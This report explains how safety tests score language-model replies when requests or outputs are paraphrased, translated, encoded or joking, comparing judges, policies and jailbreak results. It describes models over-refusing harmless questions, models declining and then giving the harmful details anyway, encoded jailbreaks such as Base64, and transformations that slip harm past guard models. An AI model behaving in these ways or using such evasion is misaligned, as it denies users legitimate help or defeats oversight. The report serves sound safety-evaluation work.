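# Measuring Harm in Language Model Outputs That Are Joking, Encoded, Translated or Paraphrased

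## How a model's reply becomes a safety score

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text. Developers first train them on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train them further to follow instructions. Part of this later training, called safety training, teaches a model to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. To measure how well safety training worked, testers send the model a set of harmful requests and count how many of its replies are harmful. They usually report the result as a percentage in a research paper or a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.

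Most safety tests use plainly worded requests. Real users also write in many languages, rephrase, joke and occasionally use ciphers, and models can answer in the same forms. Measuring harm in these forms takes the same steps as in plain text, but more of the steps can fail.

### From request to rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the procedure out formally. A tester starts with *n* plain requests, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ. A transformation *τ* changes the form of each request, or leaves it alone if the test uses plain wording. The system *L*, meaning the model together with its settings and any standing instructions from the developer, produces a reply. A judge *J*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, reads the reply and returns 1 if it meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. In the simplest case, with one attempt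 per request, the average of these verdicts is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*( *L*(*τ*(*P*ᵢ)), *P*ᵢ )

The judge compares the reply with the original plain request *P*ᵢ because the tester wants to know whether the reply fulfills that request.

Every term in the formula is a choice that affects the score. One such choice is how to average over attempts. If a single attempt at a request gets a harmful reply 10% of the time, a tester who makes ten independent attempts at the same request and counts any success will record one about 65% of the time. The choice of which system to test matters as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives as its main figure a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests for which the reply did not facilitate the requested harm. Over 16 policy areas and seven languages, this rate was 94.67% for the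 model alone and 99.53% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer product. The share of flagged replies fell from about one in nineteen to about one in two hundred with no change to the model.

Two scores can be impossible to compare if they come from different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built that test around conversations that its existing models were handling poorly, and ran it without the filters used in its products. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also advises against comparing most scores across system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change between them.

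The judge is a stand-in for what the tester wants to know, such as how an expert would rule on whether a reply breaks a written policy. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the oracle criterion and describe the judge as an often highly imperfect substitute for it. The criterion itself can also be bad. They imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but measures nothing of interest. Most studies of jailbreaking, the practice of altering requests to get past safety training, define safety as the refusal of harmful requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this definition.

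### Refusal, harmfulness and over-refusal

A reply is a refusal if it declines the request. Its harmfulness depends on what it contains, judged against a stated policy. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that neither should be confused with the riskiness of the request, since a model can fully refuse a dangerous question and give operational detail in reply to a vague or educational-looking one. Four invented exchanges show how refusal, harmfulness and the riskiness of the request can differ.

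A user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. The model replies that it cannot help with a break-in, then explains how locks of that kind fail and which tool opens them. If safety is scored by counting refusals, this reply counts as safe even though it gives the user the instructions. *SORRY-BENCH* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test built from 440 unsafe requests, therefore classifies replies by their substance. A reply counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it begins with apologies or disclaimers. Anthropic found the same pattern in a current model, Fable 5.1, which tended to refuse an explicit request and then give closely related details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says it deliberately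 grades conservatively, so some of them might have passed under a policy that gave more weight to harm reduction.

A user asks for a forged diploma, and the model replies "Sure," followed by two paragraphs about choosing good paper and being patient. The model hasn't declined the request, but its reply contains nothing usable. Xie and colleagues would still label it a refusal, although it isn't one in the everyday sense. Most replies in a test can be of this kind. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that one system, DrugAgent, refused 8.7% of explicitly harmful requests on average and gave a harmful answer to 1.3%. At least 90% of its replies were therefore neither refusals nor harmful answers, so its low refusal rate did not mean a high rate of harm.

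In the third exchange, the user asks how to kill the mould on a bathroom ceiling, and the model declines to discuss killing. This is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions of this type, such as where to buy a can of coke, and paired them with 200 unsafe contrasts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues suspected that the model was reacting to single words. They also pointed out that a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless, and it would get full marks on a test made only of harmful requests. For some users, over-refusal is worse than an inconvenience. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), on how models respond to people who disclose suicidal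 thoughts, separates refusing to assist with self-harm from refusing to engage with someone who is seeking help. Most such disclosures express distress and don't ask for harmful assistance.

In the last exchange, a user asks for a light joke to welcome a new colleague at an office party. The model writes one whose punchline depends on the idea that people from the colleague's country are stupid. The joke contains no slur and no instructions, and the request was friendly. A refusal count records the reply as ordinary compliance. An attack success rate may not cover the exchange, since nobody asked for anything harmful. Of the three measures, only the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of replies that break a stated policy, can count the reply as unsafe, and only if the policy covers demeaning content and the judge understands the joke.

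These differences can change how models rank. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design, in matched versions whose subject ranged from ordinary human proteins to toxins and dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 best separated the riskiest versions from the benign ones but ranked seventh by overall refusal. Nine of 18 leading models also tended to hedge and then help with part of the task, which a yes-or-no count cannot record. *RefusalBench* records this behaviour by using five labels (compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response), and other studies also grade how usable a reply is.

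A refusal can also come from the system surrounding the model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that generate images as well as text, counts the requests that this system blocks separately from those that the model declines in words. It then divides harmless outcomes into refusals and safe outputs. GPT-5 had a higher rate of harmless outcomes than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of GPT-5's harmless outcomes were refusals.

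### What each kind of judge reads

The oldest automatic judge is a list of phrases. Röttger and colleagues tried one that marks a reply as a refusal if it opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or a similar phrase. It marked a helpful answer about disposing of a dead pet as a refusal because the answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Phrase matching takes little compute and is still used. Weidener and colleagues use it to scan the first 600 characters of replies to a small set of requests that any model should refuse. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures how closely the beginning of a reply resembles stock refusals, and counts a match as a refusal regardless of what follows. This kind of judge does not measure harmfulness, so it would pass the reply about the shed and could not distinguish the useless diploma advice from a real recipe. It also depends on a list of phrases that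 someone wrote in advance, usually in one language.

A chat model can grade a reply if the tester gives it the request, the reply and grading instructions. It can take the whole reply into account, including a reversal halfway through. Weidener and colleagues use three such models for most of their test and take the majority label. If all three disagree, they use the most restrictive label. NVIDIA made one of the three judges, so a separate panel of two graded the NVIDIA model being tested, to keep any company's model from grading that company's own product. Judges of this kind still behave like chat models and may refuse the task. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify replies from a Mistral model, it refused in 11 cases because the material was too unsafe. A judge asked a yes-or-no question may also do little more than detect refusals, which is the method it was meant to improve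 on. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge whose verdicts on harmful requests tracked refusal almost exactly.

Guard models are classifiers trained for this one task, and many products use them as filters. Their inputs and labels differ. Yang and colleagues describe Llama Guard, which sorts content by a configurable list of hazards; WildGuard, which separately detects malicious requests, harmful replies and refusals; and Qwen3Guard, which handles many languages and uses three labels. A guard model that reads only the request cannot determine whether the reply was harmful. One that reads both can still misclassify a reply that mixes a refusal with unsafe help.

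Researchers still check other scoring methods against human labels, and human labellers need rules too. For XSTEST, two authors labelled each reply and agreed on 93.8% to 98.4% of them, depending on the model. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels to find out which automatic judges to trust. Yang and colleagues let several models propose labels, had three experts audit samples blind, and used a third label, "disputed", for replies that no one could settle. None of the seven automatic judges they tested against those labels had both the best recall (the share of truly unsafe replies it caught) and the lowest false positive rate (the share of safe replies it flagged).

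### Changing the request and changing the reply

This report covers four transformations, illustrated here with the question "How long does it take to hard-boil an egg?" A paraphrase is "How long does an egg need in hot water before it sets?" A French translation is *Combien de temps faut-il pour cuire un œuf dur ?* An encoding changes the letters by a rule, such as moving each one place along the alphabet, which turns "boil an egg" into "cpjm bo fhh". A humorous version is "The egg has booked a hot bath. When should I bring the towel?" The first three aim to preserve the meaning, but a joke usually adds to it.

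Xie and colleagues expanded their safety test by rewriting each of its 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive framings, ciphers and other languages, which added 8,800 requests. Yang and colleagues used 21 methods suited to Chinese to rewrite 538 base questions, which produced 8,877 questions.

Transforming the request causes different errors from transforming the reply. If the request is in a cipher and the reply is in plain English, the judge can read the reply easily, but the model may have failed to decode the question, answered a different one, or decoded it correctly and answered without the caution it would have shown in plain language. If the request is plain and the reply is in a cipher or in Tamil, the model's behavior may be unchanged, but the judge is no longer reliable. A judge that searches for refusal phrases will miss an encoded refusal and record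 compliance, and a guard model that cannot decode the text may label a harmful answer safe. Many tests transform both the request and the reply, so a single rate mixes the model's errors with the judge's.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested encoded requests and encoded replies separately as well as together. They labelled the results by hand because many outputs were obfuscated or contained encoding mistakes. They used a third label, "unclear", for replies that missed the topic or showed that the model had not understood.

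### Mismatched generalization

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why changing the form of a request can change the outcome. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model learns to read many kinds of text, including rare languages and encodings, in which it has seen few or no refusals of harmful requests. It can still follow instructions in these forms, but it may not refuse the harmful ones. The paper calls this mismatched generalization and distinguishes it from competing objectives, where a request creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe.

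The main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The test used 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety testing, with both request and reply encoded. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear reply 91% of the time. It mostly could not read the text, and it also failed on a harmless control request. GPT-4 could read the text and gave no unclear replies. It answered 34% of the harmful requests, compared with 3% when the requests were in plain text.

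If the explanation is right, risk should be greatest for forms of text that a model reads well but safety training has not covered, and lower for stranger forms that the model cannot follow. A more capable model would then be vulnerable to some forms that its predecessor could not read. Larger models alone would not close the gap, though extending safety training to the forms it has missed might. Wei and colleagues also argued that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a guard model that cannot decode a message cannot flag it. They called this condition safety-capability parity.

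Recent results fit the general prediction. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested four models, which gave unsafe replies to between 0.93% and 3.35% of the base questions and to between 11.68% and 30.05% of the transformed ones. Yang and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, and it does not isolate the cause of the increase. Some of the 21 methods disguise the text while others work through the instructions, so competing objectives could account for part of the increase.

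The mechanism remains unsettled too. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested and described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the idea a prominent hypothesis about failures whose causes researchers did not understand well. A high refusal rate on transformed requests is also ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the harm or may refuse anything in that form. In the 2023 data, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role play, but it also refused a harmless one framed the same way.

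## When a translation, an encoding or a joke counts as harmful

Whether a reply counts as harmful depends on the policy used to label it. The choice of policy hardly matters for a plain request for a forged passport, since almost any policy would forbid a usable answer, but it matters a good deal for a translated leaflet or a joke about a neighbour's religion. Two careful people can understand such a reply equally well and still label it differently because they follow different policies. If a study scores a judge against one of these policies, some of the "missed harm" it reports will be disagreement about the policy.

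This is clearest for translation and encoding, where written standards conflict. Yang and colleagues wrote one standard for their Chinese safety test, and OpenAI wrote another for its own models.

### Judging a reply by its meaning

Yang and colleagues label a transformed text by what it conveys to the user. If the source text breaks their policy, a faithful translation, paraphrase or encoding of it is unsafe, even if the task looks mechanical, because the model has reproduced the harmful meaning. The reply can still count as safe if the material clearly appears within criticism, risk analysis or moderation and the model does not amplify it or make it easier to act on.

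In a mild example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks a model to translate a French sentence into Chinese. The sentence describes smoking as one of life's pleasures and claims that talking about its dangers only creates panic. The model translates it accurately. Under the rubric, the source sentence crosses the policy boundary because it glamorises smoking and dismisses its health risks. The translation keeps that message without adding a warning or rebuttal, so the reference label is "unsafe". The guard model MD-Judge also labelled the reply unsafe, but another guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, labelled it safe. Yang and colleagues suggest that YuFeng-XGuard treated the exchange as a harmless translation task and ignored the sentence's meaning.

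A rule of this kind makes sense because, if the form of the task decided the label, a user could obtain almost anything by presenting it as a language exercise, and the same paragraph would be safe or unsafe depending on how someone asked for it. Yang and colleagues want a reply to keep its label however the user words the request.

The smoking label, however, depends on both a decision about translation and an earlier decision that praise of smoking is harmful. The earlier decision comes from an internal policy of 269 risk points, which Yang and colleagues have not published, so outsiders cannot check where the boundary lies. OpenAI's list of disallowed content does not include praise of tobacco. YuFeng-XGuard's verdict is therefore an error under the internal policy but an unremarkable answer under OpenAI's, and the policies' treatment of tobacco is enough to explain the difference.

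The stated reasons for the label also include the absence of any warning, rebuttal or correction, which suggests that a line of health advice might have changed the verdict. This is awkward because the Chinese sentence would have been the same, and anyone who wanted to print it on a poster could have left the advice off. A lawyer reading old French cigarette advertisements would need only the sentence itself.

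Yang and colleagues gave their third label, "disputed", to only 465 of the 37,660 replies in the dataset. Of these, 365 came from the two methods that involve encoding, and none came from the 1,076 replies to translation requests. This may be because a partly garbled cipher can leave a labeller unsure what the model conveyed, whereas a translated sentence is at least readable.

### Text that the user supplied

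OpenAI (2025) starts from a similar principle in its Model Spec, a public document describing how the company intends its models to behave, though OpenAI adds that they do not yet fully behave this way. Under the Model Spec, disallowed content counts the same whether it is in plain text or disguised, for example by being written backwards, enciphered or translated. Both OpenAI and Yang and colleagues would count an enciphered answer to a forbidden question as a violation.

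The disagreement begins when the harmful text comes from the user. OpenAI wants its models to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text that the user directly provided, even if the result would ordinarily be disallowed. The exception covers translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. OpenAI argues that users gain little from a new version of content they already have, and that many simpler tools can translate or encode text. It adds that legitimate work, including content moderation, depends on such requests.

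How far the exception reaches depends on the type of content. OpenAI uses three classes:

- Prohibited content consists only of sexual content involving minors. A model must never produce it, and the exception does not apply.
- Restricted content includes detailed instructions for dangerous or illicit activities, and sensitive personal data. Transforming text that the user supplied is the only exception. A historical or educational purpose does not open another.
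- Sensitive content, such as erotica or gore, is acceptable in suitable contexts, for instance medical or historical ones, and also when the user supplied it.

Even within the exception, the model may use only what is in the text the user supplies. It should not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit use. A link or a title does not count as supplying the text. The exception also covers only information, so a model may not carry out a forbidden act just because someone calls it a translation.

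Two of OpenAI's examples show that whether a model should comply can depend on where the material comes from. When a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make it. When another user asks the model to gather the home addresses and phone numbers of everyone who works at a company, it should decline to share them. Both requests involve private details about many people, but the first user already has them.

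This wording dates from October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes describe new guidance on teenage users and false premises, among other things, but mention no change to the rule on transformed text.

The choice of rule can change a judge's score. Suppose a test produces 100 replies. In ten, the model has written harmful material of its own. In another ten, it has faithfully translated restricted text that the user pasted in. The other eighty are harmless. A judge that flags only the material the model wrote has a recall of 50% under the rule of Yang and colleagues, by which all twenty replies are unsafe, and 100% under OpenAI's exception, by which the translations are safe. A stricter judge that flags all twenty makes no errors under the Chinese rubric, but under OpenAI's exception it wrongly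 flags ten of ninety safe replies, a false positive rate of about 11%.

Many tests avoid this problem because their requests are questions. For example, Wei and colleagues sent GPT-4 harmful questions in Base64. OpenAI's exception would not have applied, because the harmful answers came from the model. The problem arises when the request already contains the harmful statement. Half of the base items Yang and colleagues wrote are statements, and their translation method uses only these. Some of the translations they label unsafe may therefore be replies that OpenAI would want its models to give.

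### A threat, a slogan and a set of instructions

Neither rule gives a satisfying answer every time. A moderator at a small forum might receive a message in Turkish, suspect that it is a threat, and ask a model what it means. OpenAI's exception fits this request well. Yang and colleagues can also label the reply safe, since they accept moderation as a context, but only if that context is clear. A moderator in a hurry might just paste in the message and type "translate". A labeller applying the rubric strictly would then have to mark an accurate translation unsafe. A product that blocked the translation would be worse at preventing harm, because the moderator needs it to protect the person under threat.

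Suppose someone has a slogan calling an ethnic group vermin and wants it in Portuguese for a leaflet. Yang and colleagues would label a bare translation unsafe. OpenAI's reasoning concerns what the user can already read, so it is weaker here than it was for the moderator. The user gains little, but the leaflet's Portuguese readers had no access to the slogan before. Another tool could have produced the same translation, which affects how much difference this model made but doesn't settle whether its reply was harmful.

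OpenAI's rules against generating hateful content about protected groups and aiding violent extremist agendas could also apply to the slogan. The exception overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content. OpenAI's examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore, so it is debatable whether the exception covers a hateful slogan. If a user reveals an illicit aim, the model should refuse, even if it would give the same information in another context. But OpenAI does not want models to question users about their intent before deciding whether to comply, so a user who explains nothing is more likely to get the translation than one who is candid about the leaflet. OpenAI acknowledges that a model will often lack the context to recognise misuse. It says it may add precautions outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, but a test of the model alone would not measure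 them.

The exception is weakest when the user cannot read the text. Suppose someone finds a page of instructions for something dangerous, written in an old cipher or a language they do not know. A translation could give them nearly everything they lacked, because OpenAI's premise that the user already has access to the content is true only of the page, not the information on it. The strength of OpenAI's point about other tools depends on the text. Ordinary software can translate Spanish, but only a large model may be able to read a rare dialect or an unusual encoding. If mismatched generalization is right, these are also the forms that safety training covers least.

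OpenAI's ban on clarifying instructions or supplying missing parts would limit the harm, but it is hard to apply. A translator who meets an ambiguous quantity or a smudged word has to choose a reading, and that choice may be what makes the instructions work. Yang and colleagues' rule seems better for this case, because a reply that makes unreadable instructions readable provides practical help, whoever supplied the page.

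### Help, injury and spread

A translation, an encoding or a joke can cause different kinds of harm. It can help someone do something dangerous or illegal. It can threaten or degrade the people it targets. It can also spread a message to readers who would not otherwise have seen it, even if it insults nobody and gives no practical help.

The translated instructions can do harm by giving practical help. The slogan can do harm both by injuring people and by spreading a message. In the moderator's case, the threat already existed, and translating it makes further injury less likely. The smoking sentence targets no one and teaches no technique, so any harm it does comes from spreading a message. OpenAI's argument about small added risk works best for practical help, where it makes sense to compare what users could do before and after the reply. It works poorly for the spread of messages, because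 the people affected are not in the conversation.

A single "unsafe" label hides these differences, because an unsafe-response rate counts a cheerful sentence about cigarettes the same as a working set of weapon instructions. Yang and colleagues separately record whether a reply gives unsafe assistance of medium or high operational value, which partly isolates practical help. But they omit that field from the public data, so other researchers cannot use it to re-sort individual replies.

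Framing also affects each harm differently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a sample of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a line if it identifies the line as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. It breaks the rule if it presents the same line without criticism, as a common slogan of its time. In another example, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to the Islamic State, and the model breaks the rule if it writes the pamphlet, even if it condemns the group first. Criticism can change what a short quotation communicates, but it does little to a finished pamphlet because a user can remove the disclaimer and hand out the rest.

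### Jokes that demean

Humour can also give practical help. If a model writes accurate instructions for a dangerous act in the voice of a pantomime villain, the instructions are just as useful as if they were written plainly, and a tester can grade them like any others. Jokes about people are harder to grade because the harm is injury or spread, and both depend on who tells the joke and who hears it.

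The main psychological argument that such jokes matter concerns disparagement humour, which belittles a person or group for a laugh. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) cites Ford and Ferguson (2004) and two later publications by Ford for the finding that humour can relax norms against prejudice and make people more tolerant of discrimination. In Ford and Ferguson's account, many prejudiced people restrain themselves because they expect disapproval. A joke signals that this disapproval is temporarily suspended. If the listeners go along with it, those who were already prejudiced feel freer to act on their views, even if the joke persuades no one.

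Ford and three colleagues tested this idea in 2008 by comparing sexist jokes with neutral jokes and with sexist statements made in earnest. Men who scored high on hostile sexism were willing to give less money to a women's organisation after the sexist jokes than after either alternative. The difference between the sexist jokes and the earnest statements suggests that the joking form had an effect that the content alone did not. For a safety test, this would mean that humour can add to a harm as well as disguise it. But the effect appeared in men who were already high in hostile sexism, soon after they had read the jokes, so the experiment does not show that such jokes make everyone more prejudiced or that the change lasts.

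The research also provides little evidence about humour that belittles nobody. Sharshar and colleagues cite it in a passage on dark humour, a wider category that covers jokes on any taboo or sensitive subject. A patient's joke about her own operation is dark, but it doesn't suggest to listeners that discriminating against anyone is acceptable. The research supports a rule against demeaning people much more strongly than a rule against grim subjects.

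OpenAI judges jokes mainly by whom they target. In one example, a user describes himself as a short, balding professor of computer science and asks for a roast, and the model should joke about his height and hair. In another, a user wants new taunts for a schoolmate who is gay, and the model should decline and offer ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. A user can set aside the default rule against gratuitous abuse, as the professor does, but nobody can set aside the rule against hateful content, which covers slurs, insults and language that demeans people for traits such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation.

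That leaves some legitimate comedy in doubt. Suppose a deaf comedian wants help with a routine about deafness for a deaf audience. The jokes concern a protected trait and might look demeaning in writing, but they may let people laugh at experiences they share, and often at hearing people's clumsiness too. A judge that treats every mention of the trait as an attack would deny help to the people the rule is supposed to protect. But anyone can type "I'm deaf", and other people can repeat jokes written for a deaf audience to a different one.

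Satire causes a different problem because its literal meaning can be the reverse of its point. A satirist may write a speech for a pompous bigot to make bigotry look ridiculous. Under the rubric of Yang and colleagues, criticism can make a reproduced text safe, but satire criticizes through the joke itself, and an explanatory note would spoil it. OpenAI allows references to hateful material in critical, analytical or educational contexts. It lists artistic contexts for erotica and gore, but not for hate. A good satirical monologue could qualify as critical, though a judge would have to understand the joke to see that. Allowing satire also carries a risk, since some readers take it at face value and some writers call an insult satire after others object to it.

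Defenders of comic licence argue that comedy needs room to offend, because audiences understand that a stage persona is not making a sincere claim. This is a reasonable objection to policies that treat discomfort as harm, but a less convincing defence of jokes whose only content is that some group is stupid or dirty. In Ford and Ferguson's theory, such jokes loosen the norm against expressing prejudice because everyone understands that nobody is serious.

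Written definitions of harmful humour leave unclear where discomfort ends and harm begins. Sharshar and colleagues describe a harmful joke in one place as one that uses a sensitive theme to demean or target a person. Their annotation guideline is broader, covering any joke with sensitive themes capable of causing discomfort and reserving "safe" for jokes with no sensitive themes. A joke about two angels waiting for a late bus would not count as harmful under the narrower definition, but it has a religious theme, so an annotator who followed the guideline literally could not label it safe.

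## Audits of automated judges

An automated judge can apply a labeling policy badly even if everyone accepts the policy. To audit a judge, researchers run it on replies that already have trusted labels and count its mistakes. The two main results are the judge's recall and its false positive rate, which both affect every success rate later measured with the judge.

### How a judge's errors enter the score

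Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect as one line of arithmetic. If the model gets one attempt per request, and the judge makes its errors at a constant rate, then

expected reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The first product is the harm the judge catches, and the second is the harmless material it flags by mistake. Missed harm lowers the reported rate and false alarms raise it, so the rate can be too low, too high or, by chance, about right.

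In one example, two systems each give a harmful reply half the time, and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. On average, the judge reports a harm rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The systems are equally safe, but their reported harm rates differ by 14 points, and a reader could not detect this error from the judge's overall accuracy.

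In a jailbreaking study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely for harm. Such false positives were rare on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave jailbreak success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a chat model acting as judge gave 64% and 36%. Which of the two models appeared safer therefore depended on the judge.

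### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show which drug is better. Measurement validity means that each rate is a sound estimate of the quantity it stands for. Validity depends on the requests as well as the judge.

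Comparisons of jailbreaking methods often lack coherence because testers allow different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, one method scored 89% and another 31%. Testers generated 392 replies to each request with the first method and gave the judge the most promising one, but generated only one reply to each request with the second. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

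The effect of repeated attempts depends on how the risk is spread over the requests. Suppose one model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 80, while a second model answers each of the 100 one time in five. On a single attempt, both score about 20%. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model has still answered only 20% of the requests, while the second has answered nearly all of them at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. Under most sampling settings, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20%, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

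They also sent each of 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a transformation can look dangerous merely because the tester tried it many times and the plain request only once. Counting any success in 50 attempts is a reasonable way to study a persistent attacker, but then the plain requests need 50 attempts too.

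Those 160 requests also had a validity problem because some were not clearly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Without any transformation, the 160 requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, so even a perfect judge of compliance would have reported a high rate without finding much harm.

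### Four models and 37,660 replies

Yang and colleagues designed their Chinese test to audit models and judges on the same replies. Twelve of their 21 transformations apply to every base request, and the other nine apply only to statements. Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered every request once, with reasoning modes off and no external filters, for a total of 37,660 replies.

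The reference labels come mostly from stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each labelled a reply. If all three agreed, their label stood, and human experts inspected a random 20% of these cases. If they split two to one, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the reply and experts inspected 40%. If all three disagreed, Opus reviewed it and experts inspected 80%. Whenever the experts inspected a reply, their decision replaced the models' label. Experts therefore check a larger share of the replies the models disagree on, but most unanimous labels go unchecked. If all three models mislabel a reply in the same way, the error probably stays in the data, and a judge that labels the reply correctly is marked wrong.

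The four models came out as follows. The refusal rate here is the share of replies that match a list of refusal phrases.

| Model | Refusal rate | Unsafe, all requests | Unsafe, base requests | Unsafe, transformed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 53.05% | 11.06% | 0.93% | 11.68% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51.30% | 12.91% | 1.12% | 13.65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.90% | 23.63% | 3.35% | 24.87% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.72% | 28.43% | 1.86% | 30.05% |

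Ranking the models by refusal rate places the two safest correctly but reverses the other two. Kimi refused nearly three times as often as DeepSeek but still gave more unsafe replies. It also had more of the serious failures, giving unsafe help of medium or high practical value in 18.55% of its replies, compared with 13.66% for DeepSeek. As with DrugAgent, most of DeepSeek's replies were neither refusals nor unsafe.

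Testing only the base requests would also have reversed the order of these two models and ranked DeepSeek as the least safe of the four. That ranking depends on a difference of only eight replies, 18 of 538 (3.35%) against 10 (1.86%). The increase from base to transformed requests is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the larger share of statements in the transformed set.

Harm also varied by subject. Of seven categories, illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe responses to transformed requests (18.27%) but the highest rate of practically useful unsafe help (13.28%).

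### Seven judges on the same replies

Yang and colleagues then ran seven guard models on the replies to transformed requests. These included NVIDIA's NeMo Guard and PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier, as well as guard models already introduced. About 20% of the replies were unsafe according to the reference labels (7,040 of 35,043, excluding disputed cases). The last two columns below show the unsafe rate each judge would report on average if the true rate were 20% or 10%, calculated by applying the formula to the judge's measured error rates.

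| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Reports if truth is 20% | Reports if truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.12% | 3.13% | 7% | 5% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.67% | 5.65% | 10% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.11% | 8.14% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as safe | 45.40% | 6.81% | 15% | 11% |
| MD-Judge | 46.79% | 7.74% | 16% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.52% | 12.43% | 23% | 18% |
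| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as unsafe | 60.17% | 14.93% | 24% | 19% |
| PolyGuard | 43.49% | 68.88% | 64% | 66% |

The same set of replies could therefore appear in a paper as 7% unsafe or 64% unsafe. WildGuard raises few false alarms but misses more than three quarters of the unsafe replies, so it gives a rate about a third of the true one. YuFeng-XGuard gives a rate close to the true one only because its misses and false alarms roughly cancel out. Out of 100 replies, 20 of them unsafe, it would miss about seven unsafe replies and wrongly flag about ten safe ones. These errors cancel only when the true rate is near 25%. It would give a rate of about 15% for a model with a true rate of 5%, and 38% for a model that was unsafe half the time.

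Qwen3Guard has a middle label for doubtful cases, which Yang and colleagues treat as "disputed". A tester who needs a yes or no has to count these cases as one or the other, and the reported rate is 15% or 24% depending on that choice.

Most of this does not show up in the judges' accuracy. About 80% of the transformed replies were safe, so a judge that labelled everything safe would be right 80% of the time. WildGuard's accuracy was 82%, and the best in the audit was 84%. The large share of safe replies also weakens some of the audit's other evidence. Disagreement with the reference labels rose after transformation in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. But only 39 base replies were unsafe, so a judge that labelled everything safe would disagree with about 2% of the base labels and 20% of the transformed ones without having become any worse. The small number of unsafe base replies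 also makes it hard to tell how much recall the judges lost through transformation.

Two of the transformations scatter the harmful content through an otherwise ordinary-looking text. No judge caught more than 27% of the unsafe replies to either, and most caught far fewer. These two transformations also had the highest unsafe-response rates and account for nearly a quarter of all the unsafe transformed replies. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judges depend on harmful words appearing close together, though their experiment did not isolate that cause. The recall figures of 46% and 63% depend on the mix of transformations tested, and every judge's recall would have been higher without these two.

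False positive rates varied as much. PolyGuard flagged more than 98% of the safe replies to three kinds of role-play request, which suggests that it was reacting to the role-play framing and would have flagged almost any reply. Its recall on those requests looked excellent for the same reason.

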